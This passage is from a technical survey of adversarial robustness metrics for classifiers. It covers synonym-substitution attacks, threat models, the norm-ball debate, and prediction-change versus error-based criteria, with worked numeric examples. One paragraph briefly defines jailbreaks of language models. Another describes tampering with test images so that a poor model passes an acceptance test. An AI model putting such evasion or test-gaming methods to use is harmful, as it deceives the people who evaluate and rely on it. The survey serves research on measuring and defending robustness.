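The original label is sure to stay correct only if the lists contain true synonyms. Attack programs build these lists automatically, often from words that a language model rates as likely in the same position. "Good" and "bad" are both likely in "the film was …", so a word can fit the context and still change the meaning. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) makes this point and reports a survey in which crowdworkers judged 100 substitutions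 from each attack. They tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. Chiang (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, also found that a large share of the substitutions produced by four widely used methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning.

### How readers label the altered texts

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, kept altered reviews that fooled the classifier, and mixed them with unaltered ones. Participants gave the recorded label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews but only 71.86% of the altered ones.

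Because there are only two labels, a fooled classifier gives the opposite of the recorded label. So in the other 28% of cases, the participant agreed with the classifier, yet robust test error would count all of these predictions as errors. Participants also disagreed with the recorded label on 11% of unmodified reviews, so the substitutions account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

Participants gave the recorded label to 87.5% of the texts from one attack but to only 55.4% from each of two others, which is close to guessing. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether participants gave the recorded label, so a tighter limit on that number would probably not have helped. On a scale from 1 to 4, participants rated how well the texts kept their meaning at 2.11 on average. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered reviews, compared with 21.43%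 of the untouched ones. All the reviews had 50 words or fewer, so longer texts might give different results.

Stricter constraints remove many of the bad substitutions, but they also remove most of the attack's success. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether two attacks had preserved the meaning of the text, on a five-point scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack averaged 2.70. TextFooler had changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". Morris and colleagues then required greater similarity between words and between sentences, until the average rating was about 4, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews, from 86.6% to 10.6% on another, and from 93.2% to 5.3% on business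 reviews.

The choice of constraint set can also reverse a comparison between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler allowed replacement words that were less similar to the originals. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, with 95.0% versus 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones.

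Even a perfect synonym can change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

### Five kinds of attacker

In their critique of the field's rules, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five action spaces by what the attacker may submit and whether the attacker starts from a fixed input.

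| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example | Fixed starting input? | Does the formula apply as it stands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | a given input with a change that nobody can detect | no convincing one found | yes | yes |
| Content-preserving perturbation | a given input with any change that keeps its content | pirated stream of a boxing match | yes | yes, if someone can say which changes keep the content |
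| Non-suspicious input | anything that looks real to a person | disguise that gets a banned visitor past cameras and guards | no | no |
| Content-constrained input | anything that carries a required payload | spam, malware | no | no |
| Unconstrained input | anything at all | unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | no | no |

The pirate's viewers want to see the fight and will put up with odd cropping or a thick border, so the changes can be as obvious as the pirate likes. The banned visitors can send any member of their group in any disguise that looks like a real face.

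The formula averages over starting inputs, so it doesn't apply directly when there are none. If every spam message were given the same constraint set, containing all possible spam, the maximum would be the same for every message. The robust error on spam would then be 100% if any spam message could get through and 0% otherwise. Since a percentage is no longer informative, it is more useful to ask whether an error exists and how hard it is to find.

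*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image that is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. The defending classifier may decline to classify some images, but not all, and it loses if it makes one confident mistake. Because there is no labelled starting image to supply the correct answer, human judges label every submission, and an attack counts only if they all agree on the label.

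Attacks on language models raise the same problem. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Such content is unacceptable whatever the input, so the attacker has no original text to stay close to, and researchers almost always leave the constraint set unbounded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that unbounded sets make attacks and defences harder to compare.

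### The case against small norms

Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small norm. Of the five action spaces, these rules most closely match indistinguishable perturbation, the only one for which they could find no convincing real case. Attackers often gain from being less noticeable, but if an invisible change fails, they can usually try a visible one.

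The most common motivating example is a stop sign with subtle alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. An attacker who can reach the sign could instead knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Robust test error may not count the bag attack as an error, because a picture of a bag is arguably not a picture of a stop sign. The classifier may therefore be making no mistake even though the car drives through the junction.

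Gilmer and colleagues also propose the test-set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the classifier already mislabels the starting input. It can succeed against any classifier with a test error above zero, and many defences raise the test error. The CIFAR10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained for robustness mislabels about 13% of unmodified images, while the standard network in the study by Engstrom and colleagues mislabels 7%. An attacker would need about 8 attempts on average against the robust network and 14 against the standard one.

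Robust test error includes these failures, but a network with a much lower robust test error than another can still be easier to attack with unmodified inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues end their evidence with an experiment on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had then broken within its ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They required only that the digit stay recognisable. Their attack could freely change any pixel more than two steps from the bright strokes, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the picture also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network. Training with a larger radius would not solve this, because an ℓ∞ ball that contains these pictures also contains images of other digits.

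### Replies in defence of the norm ball

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that critique, disagrees with part of it in a separate subsection. His co-authors argue that a classifier that is wrong on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answers that the volume is usually irrelevant, because attackers care whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, much like the best attack on a linear classifier. It produces one point per image, and these points together have zero volume, yet most undefended networks misclassify nearly all of them.

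Goodfellow also thinks that test error alone is a poor guide to security, since it assumes that no attacker is ever present. He would weigh the two kinds of error by the conditions expected in use. If attackers supply a share p of the inputs, the overall error is

(1 − p) · test error + p · robust test error

Suppose a standard network has a test error of 7% and a robust test error of 100%, while a robust network has 13% and 53%. The robust network has the lower overall error once p, the share of inputs that are attacked, exceeds 6/53, or about 11%. For one published defence, a graph in the paper shows a break-even point of 7.1%. This assumes that every attacker keeps to the chosen constraint set, which his co-authors doubt.

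Another argument for the norm ball is that it supplies labels. Testing a classifier beyond its test set requires more labelled inputs, and asking people to label them is slow. If no change within ε alters the true class, every input in the ball around a labelled image has the same label as that image. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and two co-authors came to use the ball for this reason in an earlier paper. They meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues report that they have not.

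Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, concede that norm limits do not match real threats well. They still consider them useful to study, because a classifier that fails within a norm ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is certain if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball, as the pirate can, who is free to make faint changes as well as crude ones. But an attacker who can only put a sticker on an object cannot adjust every pixel, and might be unable to cause an error even in a classifier that fails within the ball.

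Rando and colleagues note that robustness within norm balls is still largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for vaguer problems if researchers cannot solve this one. They recommend finding similarly well-defined problems for scientific work on language models.

### Is choosing the set as hard as classifying?

A more basic objection, from a blog commentary on the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, is that specifying the right constraint set may be as hard as learning the right classifier. To say exactly which changes preserve an image's content, one would have to know which images people treat as equivalent, and that may be no easier than working out how people recognise the content.

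Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of this for distances. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly with one labelled example per class, by giving each new input the label of the nearest example. A new picture of a 3, for instance, would be closer to the example 3 than to any other example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore at least as hard as solving the classification task.

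The proof requires a distance that separates the classes completely. Robust test error requires much less, because S(x) can be just a subset of the inputs that share x's label. We can know that a shift of one pixel never changes a digit without knowing which digit it is. Tramèr and colleagues use small rotations and shifts as changes known in advance to preserve labels. Adding words to a sales pitch is another such change.

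The objection therefore holds for the complete set of label-preserving changes, but not for a partial one. However, a partial set can miss errors, so if the attacker can also make other label-preserving changes, the robust test error on the partial set is only a lower bound on the error this attacker can cause.

### Several sets and unforeseen changes

To work with partial sets, Gilmer and colleagues suggested listing several families of changes that preserve content, leaving some of them out of training, and testing on those. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports a large-scale test of this kind on 40 pretrained image networks, which were trained further to withstand ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and then tested on ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes and on common corruptions such as snow and blur. Across 7,200 measurements, convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite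 the popularity of newer designs.

A model can score well on one constraint set and poorly on another. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several norms than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm. Models trained against ℓ∞ changes were consistently weakest against ℓ1 changes.

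A stricter measure is union accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every set in a list. This is ordinary robust accuracy with the union of the sets as S(x), so it cannot exceed the lowest accuracy on any single set. It can be much lower. If 30% of inputs fail only under ℓ1, a different 30% fail only under ℓ∞, and the rest fail under neither, accuracy is 70% under each norm but 40% under the union. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, the classifier in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) labels 73.58% of unmodified images correctly and has a union accuracy of 39.65% over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its union accuracy is 18.23%, compared with about 15% to 16% for two earlier methods.

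A union of constraint sets still leaves out combinations of their changes. An image that the attacker rotates and then covers with faint noise may lie in neither the rotation set nor the ℓ∞ ball. Engstrom and colleagues found that the drops in accuracy from these two kinds of change add up.

Training against one constraint set can help or harm robustness on another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR10 network and trains it further on one attack at a time. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most attacks that imitate natural changes to an image, which suggests that norm robustness carries over more than Gilmer and colleagues allowed. But training on most of the attacks that imitate natural changes tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited attacks.

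Most methods for training against several constraint sets assume that the developer knows all of them in advance. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) drops this assumption and updates a trained model as new attacks appear, but this helps only after someone has discovered the new attack.

Even within a single family of constraint sets, the radius may be uncertain, and robust models often overfit to the radius used in training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained one network that takes the radius as an extra input. It matched or beat a collection of networks trained separately for each radius, worked at radii not used in training, and needed only 4.6% more parameters than a single network.

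## Changing the classifier's decision versus causing a wrong one

An attacker who modifies an input may change the classifier's decision without making it wrong. Whether that counts as a success depends on which label we compare the new prediction h(x') with. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three criteria. Under each, the attack succeeds on a test input x if at least one x' in S(x) meets the condition in the table.

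| Measure | Condition for success | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | What a tester must know besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change error | h(x') ≠ h(x) | prediction change | nothing |
| Robust test error | h(x') ≠ c(x) | corrupted instance | the true label of each test input |
| Error-region error | h(x') ≠ c(x') | error region | the true label of every permitted replacement |

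A "corrupted instance" is a damaged copy of x that the classifier receives, and the classifier has to recover the label of the original. The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier labels wrongly, and under the last criterion the attacker succeeds by moving an input into it.

### Which papers use which criterion

Mądry et al. and Schmidt et al. compare the prediction on the perturbed input with the original input's label. Gilmer et al. in effect use the error region in their study of concentric spheres, as do Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Many other papers count changed decisions.

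An early example is *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* by Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015). They study binary classifiers that decide by the sign of a score f(x). They measure robustness at x by the length of the shortest change that flips the sign, and average this length over all inputs. They point out that the average depends on the classifier and the distribution of inputs, but not on the true labels.

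*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its attack on the same definition. If the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest change that brings it to zero is −f(x)·w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w. With w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, this change is (−1.2, −1.6), which has length 2. A neural network's score isn't linear, so DeepFool replaces it with a linear approximation around the current point and takes the step that would bring the approximation to zero. It repeats this from each new point, without using the true label, until the prediction differs from the original one.

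Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that changes that alter a network's decision lead to "incorrect classification", but they averaged over whole test sets, including images that the network already misclassified. CaffeNet, one of their networks for photographs, had a test error of 42.6%. For the images it misclassified, the shortest change that alters the decision may well correct it. Relative to the length of the image, the average change was 0.0027 for CaffeNet and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, which had a test error of 31.3%. CaffeNet therefore looked 42% more robust than GoogLeNet. If misclassified images had counted as distance zero, and if the distances were otherwise unrelated to whether the prediction was right, the difference would have been about 19%.

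Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, use changed decisions to define two statistics. They write ρ(f, x) for the smallest ℓ∞ distance at which the decision of a classifier f at x can change. Then

adversarial frequency = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

adversarial severity = E[ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

Adversarial frequency is the prediction-change error at radius ε. Adversarial severity is the average distance to a changed decision, taken over the inputs that have one within ε. The name "severity" can mislead, because a smaller value means a more severe weakness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) still presents both statistics as measures of a network's overall robustness.

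Later papers disagree about how to classify the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that started the research on image networks. In prose, Szegedy and colleagues describe changes that make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Their formal problem is to find the shortest change r with f(x + r) = l, where l is any chosen label other than the current prediction f(x), and it doesn't mention the true label. Diochnos and colleagues list the paper under prediction change. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard read it as measuring the change needed for a misclassification, and note that their own definition differs. Both readings give the same result on images that the network classifies correctly.

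### Six inputs and three classifiers

Suppose the test inputs are the numbers −3, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4, and the true label is positive above 0 and negative otherwise. The classifier predicts positive only above 2, so its error region is every number greater than 0 and at most 2. The attacker may move each number by at most 1.

| Input | True label | Prediction | Permitted replacements | Wrong at first? | Can the decision change? | Can it differ from the original's label? | Can it differ from the replacement's own label? |
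|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | negative | negative | −4 to −2 | no | no | no | no |
| −0.5 | negative | negative | −1.5 to 0.5 | no | no | no | yes |
| 0.5 | positive | negative | −0.5 to 1.5 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 1.5 | positive | negative | 0.5 to 2.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2.5 | positive | positive | 1.5 to 3.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | positive | positive | 3 to 5 | no | no | no | no |
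| Total | | | | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The criteria give different results for two inputs. At −0.5, the attacker can move the number to 0.5, whose true label is positive. The classifier still predicts "negative", which is wrong for the new input. Only error-region error counts this case, because the prediction has not changed and still matches the original label.

The classifier is already wrong on the input at 0.5, and the attacker can't reach any input that changes its decision. Prediction-change error therefore doesn't count this input. The other two measures do, because the attacker can submit it unchanged.

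All three measures count 1.5 and 2.5, though not always for the same reason. The classifier is also wrong at 1.5 before any attack. The attacker can change that decision only by moving the number above 2, so prediction-change error counts 1.5 because the attacker can correct a mistake. At 2.5, the attacker turns a correct decision into a wrong one by moving the number to 2 or below. Test error and prediction-change error are both 2 out of 6, but 1.5 is the only number they both count.

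Two other classifiers, with the same inputs and the same radius, bring out the differences more sharply.

| Classifier | Test error | Prediction-change error | Robust test error | Error-region error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive above 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Positive above 0, which is the truth | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always positive | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The classifier that equals the truth makes no mistakes, so its error-region error is zero. It still changes its decision when the attacker moves −0.5 to 0.5 or 0.5 to −0.5. Both changes are correct because the true label changes too, but prediction-change error and robust test error count both inputs as failures.

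The classifier that always predicts "positive" never changes its decision, so its prediction-change error is zero. It is wrong on −3 and −0.5 even without an attack, and these two points make up its robust test error. Error-region error also counts 0.5, because the attacker can move it to −0.5, where the right answer is "negative" but the classifier still predicts "positive".

Prediction-change error ranks the constant classifier first, error-region error ranks the perfect one first, and robust test error puts them level.

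Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter criterion from Suggala and colleagues, which requires h(x') to differ from both c(x) and c(x'). The counts are then 3 for the classifier with its threshold at 2, 0 for the perfect one and 2 for the constant one. Suggala and colleagues then subtract the test error, which leaves 1, 0 and 0.

Average distances also depend on the criterion. For the classifier with its threshold at 2, the average distance to a changed decision is 2. The average distance to a prediction that differs from the original label is 1.67, because the two points at distances 0.5 and 1.5 are already misclassified and count as zero. The average distance to the error region is 1. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard measured the distance to a changed decision and used the fact that it is never smaller than the distance based on the original label. An upper limit on a classifier's robustness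 under their measure is therefore also an upper limit under the label-based one.

### How the measures are related

We can sort the six inputs of the first classifier by whether it was right at first and whether it is stable.

| | Stable | Not stable |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | −3, −0.5, 4 | 2.5 |
| Wrong at first | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Test error is the bottom row and prediction-change error is the right-hand column. Boundary error is the single cell with 2.5 in it.

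If S(x) contains x, robust test error covers everything except the inputs that are right and stable, since only for these does every replacement get the original's correct label. Adding up the other three cells by rows gives the identity from earlier, robust test error = test error + boundary error. Adding them up by columns gives another:

robust test error = prediction-change error + share of inputs that are wrong and stable

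In the example, both sums are 2 + 1 = 3. Prediction-change error can therefore never exceed robust test error. Subtracting one identity from the other shows how it compares with test error:

prediction-change error − test error = boundary error − share of inputs that are wrong and stable

This difference can be positive or negative. It is +2 inputs for the perfect classifier, which has boundary error but makes no mistakes, and −2 for the constant classifier, whose mistakes are all stable.

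Prediction-change error and robust test error differ by the share of inputs that are wrong and stable, so the gap between them cannot be larger than the test error. The CIFAR10 network of Schmidt and colleagues had a test error of about 13% and misclassified 53% of images under attack. If the attack found every error, the network's prediction-change error is between 40% and 53%. Bastani and colleagues treat adversarial frequency as corresponding to the accuracy on adversarial examples that other papers report. This is nearly right for a network that makes few mistakes, but for one like CaffeNet, adversarial frequency and robust test error could differ by more than 40 percentage points.

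Prediction-change error and robust test error are often equal for networks without any defence. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, tested a standard CIFAR10 network that labelled 92.90% of unmodified images correctly. Changes of up to 8/255 per colour value reduced its accuracy to 0% when chosen to cause errors and raised it to 100% when chosen to prevent them. The network's prediction could therefore be changed on every image, and both measures were 100%. The choice between them matters most for networks whose predictions are stable at many inputs, which are the networks people build and compare for robustness.

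Robust test error can't be calculated from test error and prediction-change error alone. If test error is 20% and prediction-change error is 30%, robust test error is 30% if an attack can change the decision on every misclassified input, and 50% if it can't change the decision on any of them.

Error-region error has no identity of this kind, because it depends on the true labels of inputs outside the test set. It is at least as high as test error when S(x) contains x, but it can be higher or lower than the other two measures, as the table of classifiers shows.

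### When all three agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two conditions that together make the criteria equivalent. Initial correctness means that h(x) = c(x) for every test input x, and truth proximity means that c(x') = c(x) for every x' in S(x). If both hold, h(x), c(x) and c(x') are the same label, so comparing h(x') with any of them gives the same result.

To see what each condition contributes, we keep the six inputs and vary the classifier's threshold and the radius. At radius 0.4, no input can cross 0, so truth proximity holds, but at radius 1, the inputs −0.5 and 0.5 can cross 0.

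| Threshold | Radius | Initial correctness? | Truth proximity? | Prediction-change error | Robust test error | Error-region error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | no | yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | no | no | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With the threshold at 0.3, the classifier labels all six inputs correctly but mislabels points between 0 and 0.3. The attacker can move the input at 0.5 into that interval, and the attack succeeds under every criterion.

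If the classifier is not assumed to be correct on the original inputs, prediction-change error can differ from the other two errors. With threshold 2 and radius 0.4, the classifier is wrong on 0.5 and 1.5, but no perturbation within the radius changes its prediction on any point in the example, so prediction-change error does not include either mistake.

Without truth proximity, error-region error differs from the other two measures. Under error-region error, the classifier with its threshold at 0 is again the perfect one. The other two measures count it as failing when it correctly changes its prediction to match a new true label.

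The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The undefended network that Tao and colleagues tested was wrong on about 7% of images, yet prediction-change error and robust test error agreed on every one.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice, because accurate classifiers usually satisfy h(x) = c(x) and small changes rarely alter the true label. Both conditions are needed. Diochnos and colleagues analyse problems in which a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while the definitions disagree widely. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is positive if certain bits are all 1. The classifier uses a rule of the same kind, possibly with different bits.

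Suppose the true rule labels a string positive when 10 particular bits are all 1, and the classifier requires those 10 and 90 others to be 1. The classifier is wrong only if the 10 bits are all 1 and at least one of the 90 is not, which happens for about one string in 1,024. It labels almost every string negative, so to change its decision on a typical string, an attacker has to turn every 0 among the 100 bits into a 1, which takes 50 changes on average. To cause an error, the attacker only has to change the 0s among the 10 bits in the true rule, which takes about 5 changes. The true label is then positive, but the classifier's label is still negative. Measuring changed decisions would make this classifier seem about ten times harder to attack than it is.

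Real learning algorithms can produce such rules. Diochnos and colleagues note that, for a large set of true rules, the classic algorithm FIND-S produces rules with far too many bits. FIND-S starts by requiring every bit and drops a requirement only when a positive example violates it. Positive examples are rare if the true rule requires many bits.

### The case for counting changed decisions

The main practical advantage of measuring whether a perturbation changes the classifier's decision is that it requires no labels. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, observe that error-region error usually can't be measured because perturbed inputs come without labels. Robust test error needs labels for the original inputs, so it can be measured on a test set but not on the new inputs a classifier receives in use. For example, when a hospital's system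 reads a new scan, nobody yet knows the right answer, but the system can still check whether any small change to the scan would alter its decision and, if so, pass the scan to a doctor.

Wang and colleagues describe a corresponding split in the field. Researchers studying robustness at a single input usually define it by whether the prediction changes, whereas accuracy under attack, which describes a whole network, is measured against the original labels.

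Programs that verify local robustness also work with single inputs. They try to prove that the prediction is the same on all of S(x), which is the definition of stability. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works for a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests, such as whether feature 1 is at most 10, and ends at a leaf with a label. Each leaf corresponds to a box, which is a range of values for every feature. For each box, the verifier computes the smallest change that would bring the input inside. Features already within their range stay the same, and each of the others moves to the nearer end of its range. If the whole change is within the attacker's limit, the attacker can reach that leaf. The tree is stable at the input if all the reachable leaves have the same label. The running time grows only with the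 number of nodes in the tree times the number of features.

Verification is harder when many trees vote. In one example from Calzavara and colleagues, a feature has the value 11 and the attacker may shift it by up to 2. Three trees have thresholds at 10, 12 and 17 for this feature. The attacker can change the first tree's vote by lowering the value or the second tree's vote by raising it, but not both at once, so the majority decision is stable even though two of the three trees are not. For arbitrary collections of trees, the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this by training collections in which different trees' thresholds for the same feature are more than twice the attacker's limit apart. No two trees can then be attacked through the same feature, so the verifier can add up the attacks on separate trees.

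Stability can also be useful even without an attacker. Bastani and colleagues mention a change of camera lens, different lighting and successive video frames. A system that labels the same object differently from one frame to the next is unreliable, regardless of which label is correct.

Another reason to keep robustness separate from accuracy, according to Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, is that robustness can show what a classifier has learned. In their example, small images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and those with a vertical line are also very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixel values, and a quadratic classifier can do so by responding to the direction of the line. Both have zero test error. In the four-pixel version, an ℓ2 change of 0.1, which is hardly visible, flips the linear classifier's decision,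 while the smallest change that flips the quadratic classifier's decision visibly alters the line. The paper concludes that greater robustness is a sign that a classifier has learned a stronger concept, but only among classifiers of similar accuracy. Robust test error would separate these two classifiers just as well, because neither makes a mistake on the original images.

### The case against

A classifier that gives every input the same label gets a perfect score for stability. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge this in a footnote, and Wang and colleagues raise it as an objection to using stability as the measure for a whole network. It also matters for training, because an algorithm that rewards only stability has an easy way to succeed. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* proposes a training objective with separate terms for correctness and stability:

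E[ φ(f(x)·y) + max { φ(f(x)·f(x')/λ) : x' ∈ S(x) } ]

Here y is +1 or −1, f(x) is a score whose sign gives the prediction, and φ is a loss that shrinks as its argument grows. The left-hand term is small when the score agrees with the label. The right-hand term is small when the scores of x and x' agree, and doesn't involve the label. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In a toy problem where the two labels alternate in stripes as narrow as the attacker's radius, the best classifier approaches one that always predicts +1 as λ goes to zero and the right-hand term dominates.

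A separate problem is that prediction-change error counts a failure when the attacker corrects a mistake, just as it does when the attacker causes one. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) define an adversarial example as a misclassified neighbour of a correctly classified input. They ask whether a misclassified input with a correctly classified neighbour should count as that neighbour's adversarial example. They keep their definition, under which the misclassified input itself has no adversarial example.

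Correcting a classifier's mistakes doesn't help an attacker who wants errors, so counting corrections overstates the danger. But Tao and colleagues describe how a supplier, or anyone else who can tamper with the data for an acceptance test, could use corrections to make a poor model pass by slightly altering the test images. In one experiment, they trained a network on CIFAR10 images with random labels. It correctly labelled 9.8% of unmodified test images, about the same as guessing, and 100% of images with helpful changes of up to 8/255. Another network's accuracy rose from 94.4% to 100%. With these changes, both networks would pass a test that required 99.9% accuracy.

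Tao and colleagues call these altered images hypocritical examples, and they measure the danger as the share of inputs for which some x' in S(x) has h(x') = y, particularly among inputs the model initially misclassifies. Training for robustness reduced this risk but didn't remove it. Their work is a good reason to measure corrections, but separately from errors, because the two benefit different people and do different harm. With more than two classes, prediction-change error also includes cases where one wrong label replaces another, which may not matter to anyone.

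A theorem about changed decisions may also say less about errors than it seems to. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, suppose that a generator turns d normally distributed numbers into an image, and that moving these numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t. If no label covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images with a changed decision within distance η is at least

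1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L, this is 83%. If d = 10,000, L = 1, and images are scaled to have the same average length as the vectors of d numbers, then a typical image has length about 100, and a change of length 2 is enough for 83% of images.

The theorem covers every classifier, including one that is always right. That classifier's decision changes only when the true label does, so the change is not an error. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi accept that if natural images came from such a generator, small changes would mislead human observers too. If human vision is robust to small changes, then, natural images must have some other structure. Diochnos and colleagues stress that the theorem does not guarantee a misclassification. Mahloujifar and colleagues add that the same proof method extends to errors, but only for classifiers that already make some mistakes.

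### Requiring a stable and correct prediction

In their work on tree ensembles, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call a classifier h stable at x if its prediction is the same on all of S(x), and robust at x if it is stable there and h(x) is correct. The constant classifier is then robust only on inputs that belong to its one class. In the six-input example, it is stable at all six inputs and robust at four.

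Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, instead require only that h(x') = y for every x' in S(x). They assume that S(x) contains x, which makes the two definitions equivalent. If every replacement gets the label y, so does x, and the prediction is therefore correct and never changes. Conversely, if the prediction for x is y and never changes, every replacement gets the label y. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that meet this condition, and robust test error is one minus that share.

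The definitions differ if the attacker has to change the input. In the earlier example, the classifier misclassifies the input 0.2, but the attacker has to shift it, and the classifier is right about every shifted input. The classifier is therefore robust at 0.2 under the 2024 definition, but not under the 2023 definition, because it was wrong about the original input.

A verifier for stability can check both properties with almost no change. For a decision tree, it has to confirm that every reachable leaf has the label y, not just that they all share a label. This again requires knowing y, so it works for test inputs but not for new ones.

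For new inputs, a developer can combine the share of stable predictions with an error rate estimated on a test set. At most all of the errors fall on stable inputs, so

share stable − test error ≤ share stable and correct ≤ share stable

If a classifier's predictions are stable for 70% of new inputs and its error rate is 10%, between 60% and 70% of its predictions are both stable and correct. This assumes that the new inputs come from the same distribution as the test set. These percentages also do not show which stable predictions are wrong, so a proof of stability for one scan is no evidence that the diagnosis is right.

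### Checking what a paper has counted

Some recent papers still write the condition for a changed decision and call it a misclassification. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, describe an attack as an altered input that "causes a misclassification", followed by the formula f(x̃) ≠ f(x), where x̃ is the altered input. They then define adversarial accuracy as the share of inputs at which the classifier is stable, whether or not it is right, and use it to calculate a success rate:

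success rate = 1 − adversarial accuracy / ordinary accuracy

The formula as written mixes two criteria, because the numerator includes stable mistakes and the denominator leaves out all mistakes. For the six inputs and the classifier with its threshold at 2, adversarial accuracy and ordinary accuracy are both 4/6, so the success rate is 0%. Yet the attacker can cause an error on 2.5, one of the four inputs the classifier gets right. If the numerator counted only predictions that are both stable and correct, the success rate would be 1 − 3/4 = 25%. For the constant classifier, the formula as written gives −50%.

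The difference could affect Gerlach and colleagues' results, because they choose the radius for each dataset by finding where this rate reaches 10%. For a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, the numerator then has to fall to 72%. If the numerator is the share of stable predictions, the attacker must be able to change the decision on 28% of inputs. If it is the share of predictions that are both stable and correct, the attacker only has to turn correct predictions into wrong ones on 8% of inputs, which would usually happen at a smaller radius. Their published code would show which version they computed.

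The condition h(x') ≠ h(x) is harmless if researchers first remove the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because h(x) = y for the rest and every changed decision is an error by the original label. The meaning of a reported rate therefore depends on which inputs the researchers attacked, which label they compared h(x') with, and which total they divided by. For the classifier with its threshold at 2, the attacker changes the decision on 33% of all inputs and on 25% of those classified correctly before the attack. The boundary error is 17%, and the robust test error is 50%. A paper might call any of these four figures the attack success rate.

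If the text leaves the criterion unclear, working out a constant classifier's score helps. On a balanced test set with ten classes, such a classifier would be stable on 100% of inputs, but its robust accuracy would be 10%.

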